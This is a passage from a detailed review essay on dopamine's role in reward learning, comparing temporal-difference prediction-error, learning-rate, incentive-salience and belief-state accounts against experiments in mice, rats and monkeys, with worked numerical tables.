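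TD itself could be compatible with these findings, because a learner can apply the same rule to predictions of particular sounds and flavours. Costa and colleagues favour models of this kind. But such a learner needs more than one number to represent its errors, because it must learn something different from an error about B than from an error about D. The findings therefore challenge the second and fourth claims of the textbook account more than the fifth, which concerns the algorithm.

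### Dopamine as a learning rate

All of these accounts treat dopamine as an error signal. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) propose that dopamine instead sets how much an animal learns from an error that the brain computes elsewhere.

They trained mice that had never done the task. A tone sounded, and sweetened water arrived a second after it ended, whatever the mouse did. The mice still learned to collect the water faster, partly by licking before it came and partly by reacting more quickly when it did. The researchers explain this through policy learning, in which an animal adjusts its behaviour directly according to how well it worked, without first learning what each situation is worth. The error that guides this learning is a performance error, the difference between how quickly the mouse collects the water and how quickly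 it could expect to, given its current habits. Leaving out the term that selects which connections to change, the two rules are:

| | Update | Role of dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Value ← value + α × RPE | The RPE |
| Policy learning | Policy ← policy + β × performance error | The learning rate β |

The actor in an actor-critic system also learns a policy, but it learns from an error computed from the critic's values. Coddington and colleagues drop this dependence and suggest that the ventral striatum, usually proposed as the critic, is part of the actor.

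The first evidence came from differences among nine mice. The mice with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials prepared least for it after 700 trials (a correlation of −0.85). If dopamine is the error from which a mouse learns to prepare for water, larger early responses should lead to more preparation. In the researchers' model, a mouse that reacts strongly to the water itself has a larger dopamine response and develops less preparatory licking.

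They then made the unusual prediction that extra dopamine should sometimes make learning worse. A mouse that licks early is already collecting water about as fast as it can, so chance variation mostly makes it collect water more slowly than expected. Chance variation mostly has the opposite effect on a mouse that does not lick early, because it has more room to improve. Suppose the performance errors for these two mice are −0.2 and +0.2, and the learning rate is normally 0.1.

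| Before the water arrives | Normal change in early licking | If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate | If extra dopamine adds 0.5 to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse licks | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Mouse does not lick | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.07 |

The researchers stimulated dopamine neurons for 0.15 seconds as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. Five mice received this stimulation only when they had licked early, and six only when they had not. The first group ended up licking early less than the second, and its dopamine response to the tone was also smaller. Both results match the learning-rate column and are hard to reconcile with simple reinforcement, which should have strengthened whatever the mouse had just done.

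Strong stimulation reversed the outcome. Four more mice received half-second bursts, several times the size of a natural response, on trials when they had licked early. They then licked early more often, as the reward prediction error account predicts. To fit this result, Coddington and colleagues had to model strong stimulation as a positive error as well as an increase in the learning rate. They suggest that large and small bursts may engage different receptors or circuits.

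This could explain why earlier experiments seemed to support the error account so clearly. Natural bursts in this task lasted at most 0.2 seconds, whereas Usypchuk and colleagues stimulated for two seconds. A pure learning-rate signal could not undo blocking, because an expected reward produces an error of zero, which stays zero at any learning rate. Unblocking would therefore be strong evidence against the learning-rate account only if the bursts were of natural size.

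The evidence that dopamine sets the learning rate also has weaknesses. The groups were small, and the researchers inferred the performance errors from behaviour. Joe Paton accepts in The Transmitter that policy learning may explain learning better than temporal difference (TD) learning does in some parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum. He doesn't think this rules out TD learning in the ventral tegmental area and the striatum.

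### A circuit that computes temporal differences

The strongest recent support for TD comes from *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025), a study from Uchida's laboratory of how dopamine neurons and D1 neurons in the striatum influence each other. The researchers stimulated dopamine axons in the lateral nucleus accumbens as the reward, instead of using a natural reward. Natural rewards engage much of the brain, so signals that develop during ordinary training could come from almost anywhere.

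One odour led to stimulation on 75 percent of trials and another led to nothing. The researchers matched the stimulation's strength to each mouse's response to a drop of water. During up to 30 days of training, dopamine in five mice began to rise at the first odour and dip when the stimulation did not come, and the response to expected stimulation shrank. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed none of these changes.

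Meanwhile, D1 neurons responded more and more to the odour that predicted stimulation. They did not respond to the dopamine itself. This is the pattern expected of neurons that encode a prediction of reward. D2 neurons did not change in this way. These results are direct evidence for part of the textbook account's third claim, that dopamine drives learning by changing how striatal neurons respond to whatever preceded it.

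The learned signals were only about 5 percent as large as the response to unexpected water. Coddington and colleagues had found no dopamine response to a light that predicted stimulation of roughly natural size, even after 750 trials, and had taken this as evidence against value learning. But the two results may be compatible, because Coddington and colleagues could not have detected a response as small as 5 percent. The average response to water in their experiments was about one unit on their scale, and they measured the response to the light as 0.0 ± 0.2 units.

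Campbell and colleagues also tested how D1 neurons affect dopamine in mice that had not learned the task. They activated D1 neurons in seven patterns, including steady trains of different strengths and ramps that rose or fell. If D1 activity represents value, dopamine neurons should signal the TD error of each pattern. With no reward, the error is γV(next) − V(now). The table shows this error for a value that appears, stays level and then disappears, with γ = 0.9.

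| Moment | TD error if value is 1 | TD error if value is 2 | Simple change if value is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears | +0.9 | +1.8 | +2 |
| Value stays level | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Value disappears | −1 | −2 | −2 |

TD and a simple measure of change predict different results in the middle row. During steady activation, dopamine settled below its baseline, and lower still when the activation was stronger, as TD predicts. It also jumped at the start of each steady train and dropped at the end. Recordings from individual dopamine neurons showed the same pattern.

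Dopamine neurons began to fire within 50 milliseconds, which is surprising because D1 neurons inhibit their targets. Campbell and colleagues think that D1 neurons inhibit other cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons, and that a slower inhibitory effect follows. The quick excitation supplies the current value, and the slower inhibition subtracts the value from a moment before. The balance between the two sets the discount factor, which they estimated at 0.53 per second. Masset and colleagues had estimated a similar 0.56 from mice waiting for rewards, but Sousa and colleagues had found about 0.9.

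In a final experiment, the researchers temporarily shut down the lateral accumbens with a drug. Dopamine neurons then responded much more to expected water and less to the odour that predicted it, but their response to unexpected water did not increase. Removing the animal's expectation of water should have exactly these effects. Mouth movements also increased, but they did so for both expected and unexpected water, so they cannot explain why the neurons' response increased only for expected water.

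The circuit computes an RPE if its D1 neurons predict reward, but it could also compute an error from a prediction of something else. Activating D1 neurons in the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum produced similar responses in those regions, but the researchers did not test the tail of the striatum. A TD circuit is therefore compatible with the prediction errors about neutral sounds that Costa reported.

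In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Nathaniel Daw calls the study "really beautiful", while Vijay Namboodiri says it does not completely rule out his rival model, which also compares the present with the recent past. Kauê Costa points out that the researchers measured facial movements but did not show that the stimulation changes what mice choose. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* partly fills this gap. In that study, mice made repeated choices to obtain dopamine stimulation, and neurons in the striatum, especially its dorsolateral part, came to represent the value of the options. This location fits poorly with the textbook's sixth claim, that the critic is in the ventral striatum.

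### The limits of artificial stimulation

Coddington's experiments in mice showed that the strength and duration of a dopamine burst can change its effect, and its frequency can too. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* reports experiments in which animals could stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Pulses at 20 per second, which approximate the natural error signal at a reward, did not act as a reward comparable to food. Pulses at 50 per second acted as a specific reward that the animals could represent like any other event. Cues paired with the stimulation did not increase reward-seeking in general at either frequency, although they should have if dopamine simply attached value to them. An animal's willingness to work for strong stimulation is therefore poor evidence that natural bursts are rewarding.

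Light also makes many dopamine neurons fire together, whereas natural bursts differ between neurons and regions. This could matter a great deal, because stimulating the tail of the striatum has taught mice to avoid a port, while stimulating the ventral striatum teaches them to prefer it. If natural errors about a sound and about food involve different combinations of neurons, uniform stimulation cannot reproduce either. It might still help the animal learn about whatever it is experiencing, which would explain why the same stimulation seems to teach value in one experiment and links between sounds in another.

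Dopamine can also change behaviour immediately. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that animals' responses to cues depend partly on this direct effect. In *Dopamine supports reward prediction to constrain reward seeking*, suppressing the dopamine response to a cue made animals search more for reward and check the food port less. A change in port visits during stimulation could therefore reflect motivation, so the blocking experiments test the cues later, with the light off. Bakhurin and colleagues found immediate effects on movement and no effect on learning, but the unblocking and sensory preconditioning results are hard to explain unless dopamine also affects learning.

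Silencing dopamine neurons avoids unnaturally large bursts, and experiments by Maes and Sharpe show that some learning fails without the natural signal. But learning would stop whether silencing removed the error or set the learning rate to zero. Silencing can distinguish these accounts only if it makes an animal unlearn something while the reward still arrives, because a learning rate of zero would also prevent unlearning.

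## Mice with no dopamine or too much, and the theory of incentive salience

Optogenetic experiments show how an extra or missing burst of dopamine affects learning, but they don't show whether animals need dopamine to learn about rewards at all. In some tasks, rats and mice with almost no dopamine still learn about rewards, although they barely seek them. Observations like these led the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson to propose that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive rather than teaching the animal what they are worth.

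### Liking, wanting and learning

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced pleasure. According to Scientific American's *Dopamine*, Berridge expected to confirm this by giving sweet food to rats whose dopamine neurons Robinson had destroyed. The rats never looked for food and would have starved if not fed, but they licked their lips at sweet tastes as normal rats do.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, divided reward into liking (the pleasure of getting it), learning (knowing what predicts it) and wanting. Wanting, which they also call incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a cue or reward, and it need not involve a conscious wish. In their theory, other parts of the brain learn that a cue predicts food, and dopamine determines how strongly the cue attracts the animal. This contradicts the textbook account's third claim,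 that dopamine causes learning. Both theories predict a burst of dopamine at a cue for food, so recordings of that burst cannot show which theory is correct.

To measure liking separately from wanting, Berridge and Robinson used the taste-reactivity test. They infused liquid into a rat's mouth through a thin tube, filmed its face and counted its movements in slow motion. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at sweet tastes, and they gape and rub their chins at bitter ones. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* notes that monkeys and human infants share many of these expressions. The rat does not have to approach the liquid or choose to drink it, so the test works even if the rat has no motivation to seek food.

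The researchers used a toxin to destroy the dopamine fibres of 28 rats. They analysed the 12 that refused all food for the 17 days of the first experiment and were kept alive with liquid food delivered to the stomach. Eight had lost more than 98 percent of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum, and three of those eight had also lost about 99 percent in the accumbens. The 12 rats made as many positive reactions to sugar as the controls did, and both groups made more when the sugar was stronger.

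The depleted rats could also learn. The researchers gave eight of them a new sweet liquid and then injected lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings, they showed the same shift towards disgust as the controls. Diazepam, a tranquilliser that makes tastes more pleasant to normal rats, had the same effect in depleted rats. In the three with the least dopamine, it raised the average number of positive reactions to sugar from 4.7 to 14.3, although with so few rats the difference was not statistically significant.

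Too much stimulation, by contrast, increased wanting. When Berridge and Valenstein electrically stimulated rats' lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine neurons among others, the rats ate avidly. But the rats showed no more positive reactions to food than before, and if anything showed more disgust.

Some researchers doubt that liking is independent of dopamine. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* cites studies in which drugs that block dopamine receptors shortened rats' bursts of licking sugar water, just as diluting the sugar does. A review that Berridge co-wrote, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, replies that a rat must want to drink before it will lick, so licking partly measures wanting. That is plausible, but the case for separating wanting from liking then depends heavily on one test.

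The evidence on learning is also limited. The rats learned that a good taste had turned bad, and Berridge and Robinson acknowledge that they did not test whether learning could make a taste better. Learning without dopamine also does not show that dopamine plays no part in learning in normal animals. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* reports that in intact rats, sugar triggered less dopamine release in the accumbens after the rats had learned to associate it with illness.

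### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Genetic methods can remove dopamine without surgery. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes how Richard Palmiter's laboratory bred mice that lack an enzyme needed to make dopamine. The mice eat less and less and die at about three weeks unless they receive L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. A daily injection restores dopamine for about eight hours. Researchers can therefore keep the mice alive and test them 18 to 24 hours after an injection, when they have less than 1 percent of the normal amount of dopamine.

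In 2003 Carla Cannon and Palmiter reported that these mice still preferred sucrose to water when they had no dopamine. Learning is harder to test, because the mice hardly move. In 2005 Siobhan Robinson, also of Palmiter's laboratory, and her colleagues gave the mice caffeine, which makes them active without restoring dopamine. They then let the mice explore a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. According to *Dopamine in the Brain*, when L-dopa restored the mice's dopamine on a later day, they showed what they had learned.

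Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter (2005), in *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice*, separated learning from motivation more thoroughly. They used a box with two compartments that differed in colour, floor and smell. On three consecutive days, each mouse received saline in one compartment and morphine in the other, with no dopamine or caffeine in its system. The mouse then explored the whole box with caffeine or L-dopa to get it moving. The table compares these results with those from the maze and a later lever experiment.

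| Task | State during learning | State during test | Result without normal dopamine production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food in a maze | Caffeine, no dopamine | L-dopa | Mice knew where the food was |
| Morphine, 5 or 10 mg/kg | No dopamine | Caffeine, no dopamine | Mice preferred the morphine side |
| Morphine, 2.5 mg/kg | No dopamine | Caffeine, no dopamine | No preference |
| Morphine, 2.5 mg/kg | No dopamine | L-dopa | Mice preferred the morphine side |
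| Lever for food | Caffeine, no dopamine | Same sessions | No preference for the food lever |

The two rows for the low dose of morphine are the most informative. Both groups of mice trained without dopamine, but only those with dopamine at the test showed a preference. They must have learned where they had received the drug, and dopamine affected whether they acted on what they had learned. Hnasko and colleagues concluded that dopamine is important for seeking rewards but not essential for enjoying them or learning about them.

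Caffeine complicates the maze experiment. It blocks receptors for adenosine, which counteracts dopamine in many striatal neurons, so it may mimic some of dopamine's effects. But it could hardly mimic a prediction error, because it acts throughout a session regardless of when the food arrives. In addition, the mice in the morphine experiment received no caffeine during training.

The brains of these mice might have found other ways to learn as they developed. Hnasko and colleagues consider this unlikely, because L-dopa gave the mice dopamine for part of every day, and they never found a way to eat without it. The daily injections raise a different problem. Dopamine returned within hours of each training session, which is far too late to act as a prediction error, but it might still have contributed to learning by helping the brain store what the mice had just learned.

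The strongest objection is that remembering where something good happened may depend mainly on areas such as the hippocampus, whereas the textbook account is about learning in the striatum. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Siobhan Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) gave the mice a choice between a lever that delivered food and one that did not. With L-dopa the mice learned as well as controls, but with caffeine they showed no preference for the food lever. Restoring dopamine to the dorsal striatum with a virus was enough to restore learning. An actor that received no teaching signal would fail in this way, but so might a mouse that knew about the food and did not want it.

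A study of monkeys leaves the same ambiguity. Yan, Rizak and colleagues (2015), in *Severe dopaminergic neuron loss in rhesus monkey brain*, found that monkeys with mild symptoms of dopamine loss formed and kept a normal preference for a place where they had received morphine, but maintained it less well once their symptoms were severe. The monkeys could have forgotten the place or lost the drive to go there.

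### Mice with too much dopamine

Dopamine neurons use a protein called the dopamine transporter to take back much of the dopamine they release. Susana Peciña and colleagues, in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003), studied mice with only 10 percent of the normal amount of this protein and 70 percent more dopamine outside their cells. These mice ate and drank more than normal mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start sooner, paused less and resisted distractions better. But they did not show more positive reactions to the taste of sugar than normal mice did.

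They also needed fewer trials to learn the runway, which could mean that they learned faster or that they were more eager to run. In 2006 Barbara Cagniard and colleagues reported that such mice worked harder for food in other tasks but learned no faster. In another experiment that year, the team controlled for both learning and development by training normal mice before reducing the transporter. The mice immediately put more effort into what they had already learned.

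These results are less of a problem for the RPE account than they may seem. In the second of Cagniard's studies, the change raised the steady firing of dopamine neurons and slowed the removal of dopamine, but left burst firing unchanged. In the textbook account, bursts and dips drive learning, so a higher baseline need not speed it up. Dopamine could drive wanting through its baseline and learning through its bursts, and Berke's laboratory found that it can affect both.

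It is also unclear whether extra dopamine makes a reward more attractive. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments by John Salamone in which changing dopamine altered how hard animals would work for the better of two foods, but not which food they preferred when both were easy to get. On this reading, dopamine makes effort less of a deterrent. A runway test cannot distinguish this from wanting the sugar more, because the mouse has to run to reach it.

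### Weakening the bursts alone

If bursts of dopamine neuron activity cause learning, mice with weak bursts should learn badly even when their steady dopamine is normal. In 2009 Larry Zweifel and colleagues tested this by removing NMDA receptors from dopamine neurons in mice. These receptors respond to glutamate and help the neurons fire in bursts. The mice learned poorly in several cue-dependent tasks, although many other behaviours that require dopamine remained normal.

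In 2010 Jones Parker and colleagues found an exception in which mice with the same mutation learned at a normal rate to go to a food dispenser when a cue came on. Food triggered less dopamine release in these mice than in normal mice, but their dopamine response to the cue developed just as quickly. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor, D1, prevented normal mice from learning the task, so the learning did require dopamine.

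Parker's mice still had bursts, only smaller ones, so the experiment does not show that animals can learn the task without bursts. But the mice learned at normal speed, which a simple TD model does not predict. In that model, halving every error halves every correction, so learning should slow down. Supporters of TD would have to assume that a small burst has nearly the same effect on synapses in the striatum as a full one.

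### Rats that chase the cue and rats that wait for the food

Normal rats can also learn what a cue predicts without coming to want the cue. Suppose a lever slides into the cage for a few seconds and then a pellet drops into a cup, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and gnaw it as if it were food. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the cup and wait. Both know that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers seem to find the lever itself attractive.

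Shelly Flagel and colleagues compared sign-trackers with goal-trackers in 2011, using two lines of rats bred to show mostly one behavior or the other. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response in the core of the accumbens moved from the food to the lever during training, as RPE predicts. The response did not shift in goal-trackers, even though they learned just as well. The researchers also trained rats while a drug blocked their dopamine receptors, then tested them without the drug. Goal-trackers behaved as if they had trained normally, but sign-trackers had not learned to approach the lever.

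This supports Berridge and Robinson's separation of prediction from attraction but counts against the strict form of their theory. If dopamine only determined how attractive a known cue currently is, sign-trackers should have approached the lever as soon as the drug wore off. They seem to have needed dopamine to learn the attraction.

The absence of an RPE pattern in goal-trackers may also depend on the procedure. In 2018 Matthew Roesch's laboratory shortened the waits between trials. The rats mostly went to the cup, as goal-trackers do, yet their dopamine showed the classic RPE pattern, responding to the cue and no longer to the expected food.

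### A cue for disgusting salt

The most striking evidence for incentive salience comes from a cue that rats had learned to avoid. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with three levers. One lever came before an infusion of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater, another before an infusion of sugar solution, and the third before nothing. The salt and sugar levers each came with a different sound. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

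The researchers then injected drugs that deplete the body of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever. When they later received the salt, they liked it, but tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. Days later, once their sodium was back to normal, the rats largely lost interest in the salt lever again.

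TD learning cannot produce this change if the brain stores only a cached value for the lever. Suppose the salt taste was worth −1 during training, so the lever also came to be worth −1. In the depleted state the taste would be worth +1, but the rat does not know that yet. The table uses a learning rate of 0.2 and compares the actual test, in which nothing followed the lever, with a hypothetical test in which salt followed it.

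| Times the depleted rat has met the lever | Lever's value if nothing follows | Lever's value if salt follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| 2 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −0.41 | +0.18 |

Only the first row matters, because the rats approached the lever at once. A TD learner would still avoid it. Over repeated trials without salt, the lever's value would climb towards zero but never become positive. Treating "lever while short of sodium" as a separate state does not help, because the rat has never been in that state, so the state's value would start at zero or carry over from the old −1.

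The rats must have remembered that the lever led to a salty taste and evaluated that taste according to their current need. An ordinary planner with a map of the task could predict the taste, but would value salt by past experience, which had always been horrible. In earlier studies by other researchers, rats newly short of sodium did not choose actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted it again. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue makes the difference. Steven Byrnes attributes the result to innate circuits that combine a learned prediction of salt with the body's need for it.

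The experiment provides less evidence about dopamine itself. In other rats, the salt lever and sodium depletion together greatly increased a marker of neural activity in the accumbens and the ventral tegmental area. But the researchers did not block dopamine, and the marker does not show whether the active cells were dopamine neurons. A change in the value of salt also does not contradict RPE. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the activity of dopamine neurons fell below its resting level when normal rats tasted salt, but that when rats were short of sodium, these neurons responded even more strongly to salt than to sugar. An RPE signal should change in this way if the body's needs determine what counts as a reward.

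### Attempts to combine wanting with prediction error

In 2003 Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague proposed that incentive salience is the value V learned by TD. Dopamine prediction errors would update this value and also bias the animal towards valuable options. This explains why animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for a reward, as if the reward had stopped coming. But the value can change only through new errors, so the salt lever would still repel a salt-depleted rat.

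Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, kept the learned values and added a factor κ for the body's current state. It acts on the reward that a cue brings to mind, in one of two ways:

wanting = κr + γV(next state)

wanting = (r + log κ) + γV(next state)

When κ is 1, the multiplicative and additive forms both reduce to the ordinary TD value. Hunger or a stimulant raises κ, and being full lowers it. Multiplying by κ can increase a positive value, but with κ = 10 it would turn the salt's −1 into −10. Adding ln κ instead gives −1 + 2.3 = +1.3, so the lever becomes attractive. Zhang and colleagues rejected a negative κ because it would rank several rewards in reverse order.

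They also used the model to explain an experiment in which rats received two cues in a row before sugar. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the first cue has a value of 0.9 and the second 1. Doubling κ leaves the first cue at 0.9, because no reward comes directly after it, but raises the second to 2. In rats given amphetamine, which increases dopamine, neurons in the ventral pallidum (an output region of the accumbens) indeed shifted their firing towards the second cue. Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, incentive sensitization, holds that drugs can cause a lasting increase in wanting of this kind.

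The model fits the salt result but does not fully explain it. To fit the behaviour, κ has to be large for the salt lever and stay at 1 for the sugar lever, so the brain must already know which lever stands for salt and that the body lacks salt. Zhang and colleagues state that each appetite has its own κ but do not say how the brain links a cue to the right one. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes a later model that also lets the body's state change the usefulness of a learned reward.

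Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, asks why animals need liking at all if wanting decides what they do. Food proves its worth only after digestion, long after the choice to eat it, which makes credit assignment difficult. Dayan suggests that a pleasant taste supplies an early estimate. Computer scientists call this potential-based shaping, and it adds the change in an estimate φ to the TD error. Without discounting, the error becomes:

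δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Suppose a sweet drink has no nutritional value, and φ is 2 from the first sip until digestion. The sip produces an error of +2. When digestion delivers nothing, φ returns to zero and produces an error of −2. At first the animal learns to want the drink, but as the later error propagates back through the learned values, it cancels the earlier one and the animal stops wanting the drink. A nutritious but bland food instead gains value slowly and keeps it. To Dayan's knowledge, nobody had yet run this comparison on animals.

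This would allow liking to survive the loss of dopamine, because the brain could estimate φ from taste without dopamine and use dopamine only for the error. It also keeps the TD rule intact. But the lever in the salt experiment still gets its value from past errors. A change in how the rat evaluates salt could alter the error when it tastes salt, but the rats approached the lever before they had tasted salt again.

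## Models in which the animal infers a hidden state

A TD learner stores a value for each state, so its predictions depend on how states are defined. Simple models define them by what the animal can see and hear and the time since the last cue. But situations that look identical can call for different expectations. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* points out that people behave differently on weekdays and weekends without having to relearn each Saturday what going to work is worth. They know which kind of day it is even though the world looks the same when they wake up.

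In 2006 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain might infer hidden states and run TD on them. This would explain many of the findings that contradict simple TD, so hidden states have become a main defence of the textbook account. Critics object that its defenders can invent whatever states they need.

### Values computed over beliefs

The animal's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states. It updates each probability b(i) by Bayes' rule at every moment, even when nothing happens:

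b(i) ∝ P(observation | state i) × Σⱼ P(state i follows state j) × previous b(j)

The sum carries the old belief forward in time, and the first factor favours states that make the latest observation likely. The learner then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each state has a learned weight w, and value is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the probability of its state:

V = w₁b(1) + w₂b(2) + …

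The error is the usual one, computed on beliefs:

δ = r + γV(next belief) − V(current belief)

Each weight then changes by αδb(i). If an animal assigns a probability of 75 percent to being in one state and 25 percent to being in another, the first state's weight changes three times as much as the second's.

Suppose a cue signals juice worth 1, which comes after one, two or three seconds with equal probability. In one version of the task, the juice always comes. In the other, 10 percent of trials have no juice, and the animal cannot tell in advance which ones. Of 100 trials in this second version, 30 bring juice after one second. If it has not come by then, 60 of the remaining 70 trials will still bring it, so the animal's belief that juice is coming falls from 0.90 to 0.857. After two seconds without juice, 30 of the remaining 40 trials will bring it, so the belief falls to 0.75.

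Let γ be 0.95 per second. If the juice is certain, its value just before the last possible moment is 1. Just before the middle one, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975, because the juice is equally likely to come now or a second later. The same reasoning gives 0.951 for the first moment. If the juice is uncertain, the animal multiplies these values by its belief that juice is coming, since a trial without juice is worth 0.

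| Juice arrives after | Value if juice is certain | Error | Belief that juice is coming, if 10% of trials have none | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.951 | 0.049 | 0.900 | 0.856 | 0.144 |
| 2 seconds | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.857 | 0.836 | 0.164 |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

The error falls with delay when juice is certain and rises when it is uncertain. A simple TD learner whose clock keeps running after the juice arrives would show neither pattern. It would predict a third of the juice at each possible delivery time in the first version and 0.3 in the second, so its errors would be 0.67 and 0.70 respectively, whatever the delay.

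### Rewards that may not come

*Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time* (Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) reports this kind of experiment on mice, with an odour as the cue and delays from 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. The dopamine response to the reward was smaller after longer delays when every trial was rewarded, but larger after longer delays when 10 percent of trials were unrewarded.

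A follow-up, *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty* (Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida, 2018), found the same opposite trends in eight new mice, four in each version of the task. Animals judge long waits less precisely, but that alone does not explain the rise, because a reward after 2.8 seconds produced a smaller response when it followed an odour that always had that delay.

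They then used a drug to silence much of the medial prefrontal cortex on one side of the brain. Dopamine responses stayed the same in the version with certain rewards, but their upward trend disappeared in the uncertain version. The share of neurons that responded less to later rewards rose from 12 of 41 to 24 of 47, as would be expected if the reward were certain. Dopamine still dipped at the right time when an expected reward failed to come, so the brain could still track time.

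The upward trend alone does not show that mice compute probabilities. A learner whose clock stops when the juice arrives could learn the values in the table directly, because in this task the time since the cue determines what the belief should be. The prefrontal result is harder to explain this way, since the clock still seemed to work, but that result has two weaknesses. Starkweather and colleagues had to impair the belief in 60 percent of their simulations to match the data. The mice's licking also did not change, although a mouse that had stopped considering the possibility of no reward should have licked differently. Both may have occurred because the researchers left the other side of the prefrontal cortex intact.

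### Medium rewards and uncertain judgements

Beliefs can also make a smaller reward produce a larger error. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, trained 11 mice with a single odour that came before either 1 or 10 microlitres of sugar water. The amount stayed the same within each block of five trials, so a mouse could tell from the first reward which kind of block it was in. After more than 20 days of training, the researchers added rare blocks with rewards of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres.

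The table compares two learners' errors on the second trial of a block. One has a single expectation, the average of 5.5 microlitres. The other uses the first reward to infer whether it is in a small-reward or large-reward block. The probabilities it uses are illustrative.

| Amount, in microlitres | Error with one expectation | Belief in a large block | Amount expected | Error with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
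| 1 | −4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | +2.1 |
| 8 | +2.5 | 0.9 | 9.1 | −1.1 |
| 10 | +4.5 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

On the first trial of a block, dopamine rose steadily with the amount of reward, so the mice could tell the new amounts apart. On the second trial it no longer rose steadily, and only models with beliefs reproduced the shape of the response. Faster learning from the first reward could not explain this, because it would shrink every error in the second column by the same proportion. From the second trial to the third, the mice also began to lick more before the smaller of the new amounts and less before the larger ones, as expected from the errors in the last column.

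One detail fits less well. After a small block, the mice licked more at the start of the next block, apparently because they anticipated a change, but their dopamine response to the odour still reflected the block that had just ended. If a single belief controlled both licking and the dopamine response, they should have changed together.

An animal can also be unsure of what it has seen. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Belief in Choice Accuracy during a Perceptual Decision*, Lak, Nomoto and colleagues (2017) recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys making difficult visual judgements. The neurons' responses varied with how likely the monkey was to be right on that trial, even before it began to report its choice. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a monkey that is 90 percent sure should have a prediction error of 0.1 when the reward comes, and one that is 60 percent sure should have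 a prediction error of 0.4. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, Lak, Okun and colleagues found that dopamine activity in mice before the outcome closely followed confidence multiplied by learned value, which is a belief-weighted sum in which a wrong answer is worth nothing.

Inference also matters when an animal chooses between two options and the better one changes without warning. A simple learner updates its estimate of only the option it just tried, but an animal that knows that only one option is good at a time learns about both from every outcome. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice strongly reflected learning about both options.

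However, dopamine may not update the belief. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices* describes an experiment in which mice had to infer which of two hidden states the task was in. Their dopamine signalled errors based on inferred values, and rewards strongly influenced their next choices. Yet neither activating nor silencing dopamine neurons at the outcome affected those choices. In a network model of the task, the frontal cortex learned to track the hidden state by predicting upcoming observations, while the basal ganglia slowly learned values from dopamine. This restricts the textbook's claim that dopamine causes learning, because a reward can change behaviour immediately by changing what the animal believes. Berke's rats did repeat a choice after a burst of dopamine at the outcome, perhaps because their two ports delivered rewards independently, which left less to infer.

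### Separate predictions for separate rewards

In Schultz's recordings, juice that came early seemed to cancel the prediction of juice at the usual time. Belief-state models explain this by proposing that an animal that has had its juice infers that the trial is over. But this explanation does not work if a trial contains more than one reward.

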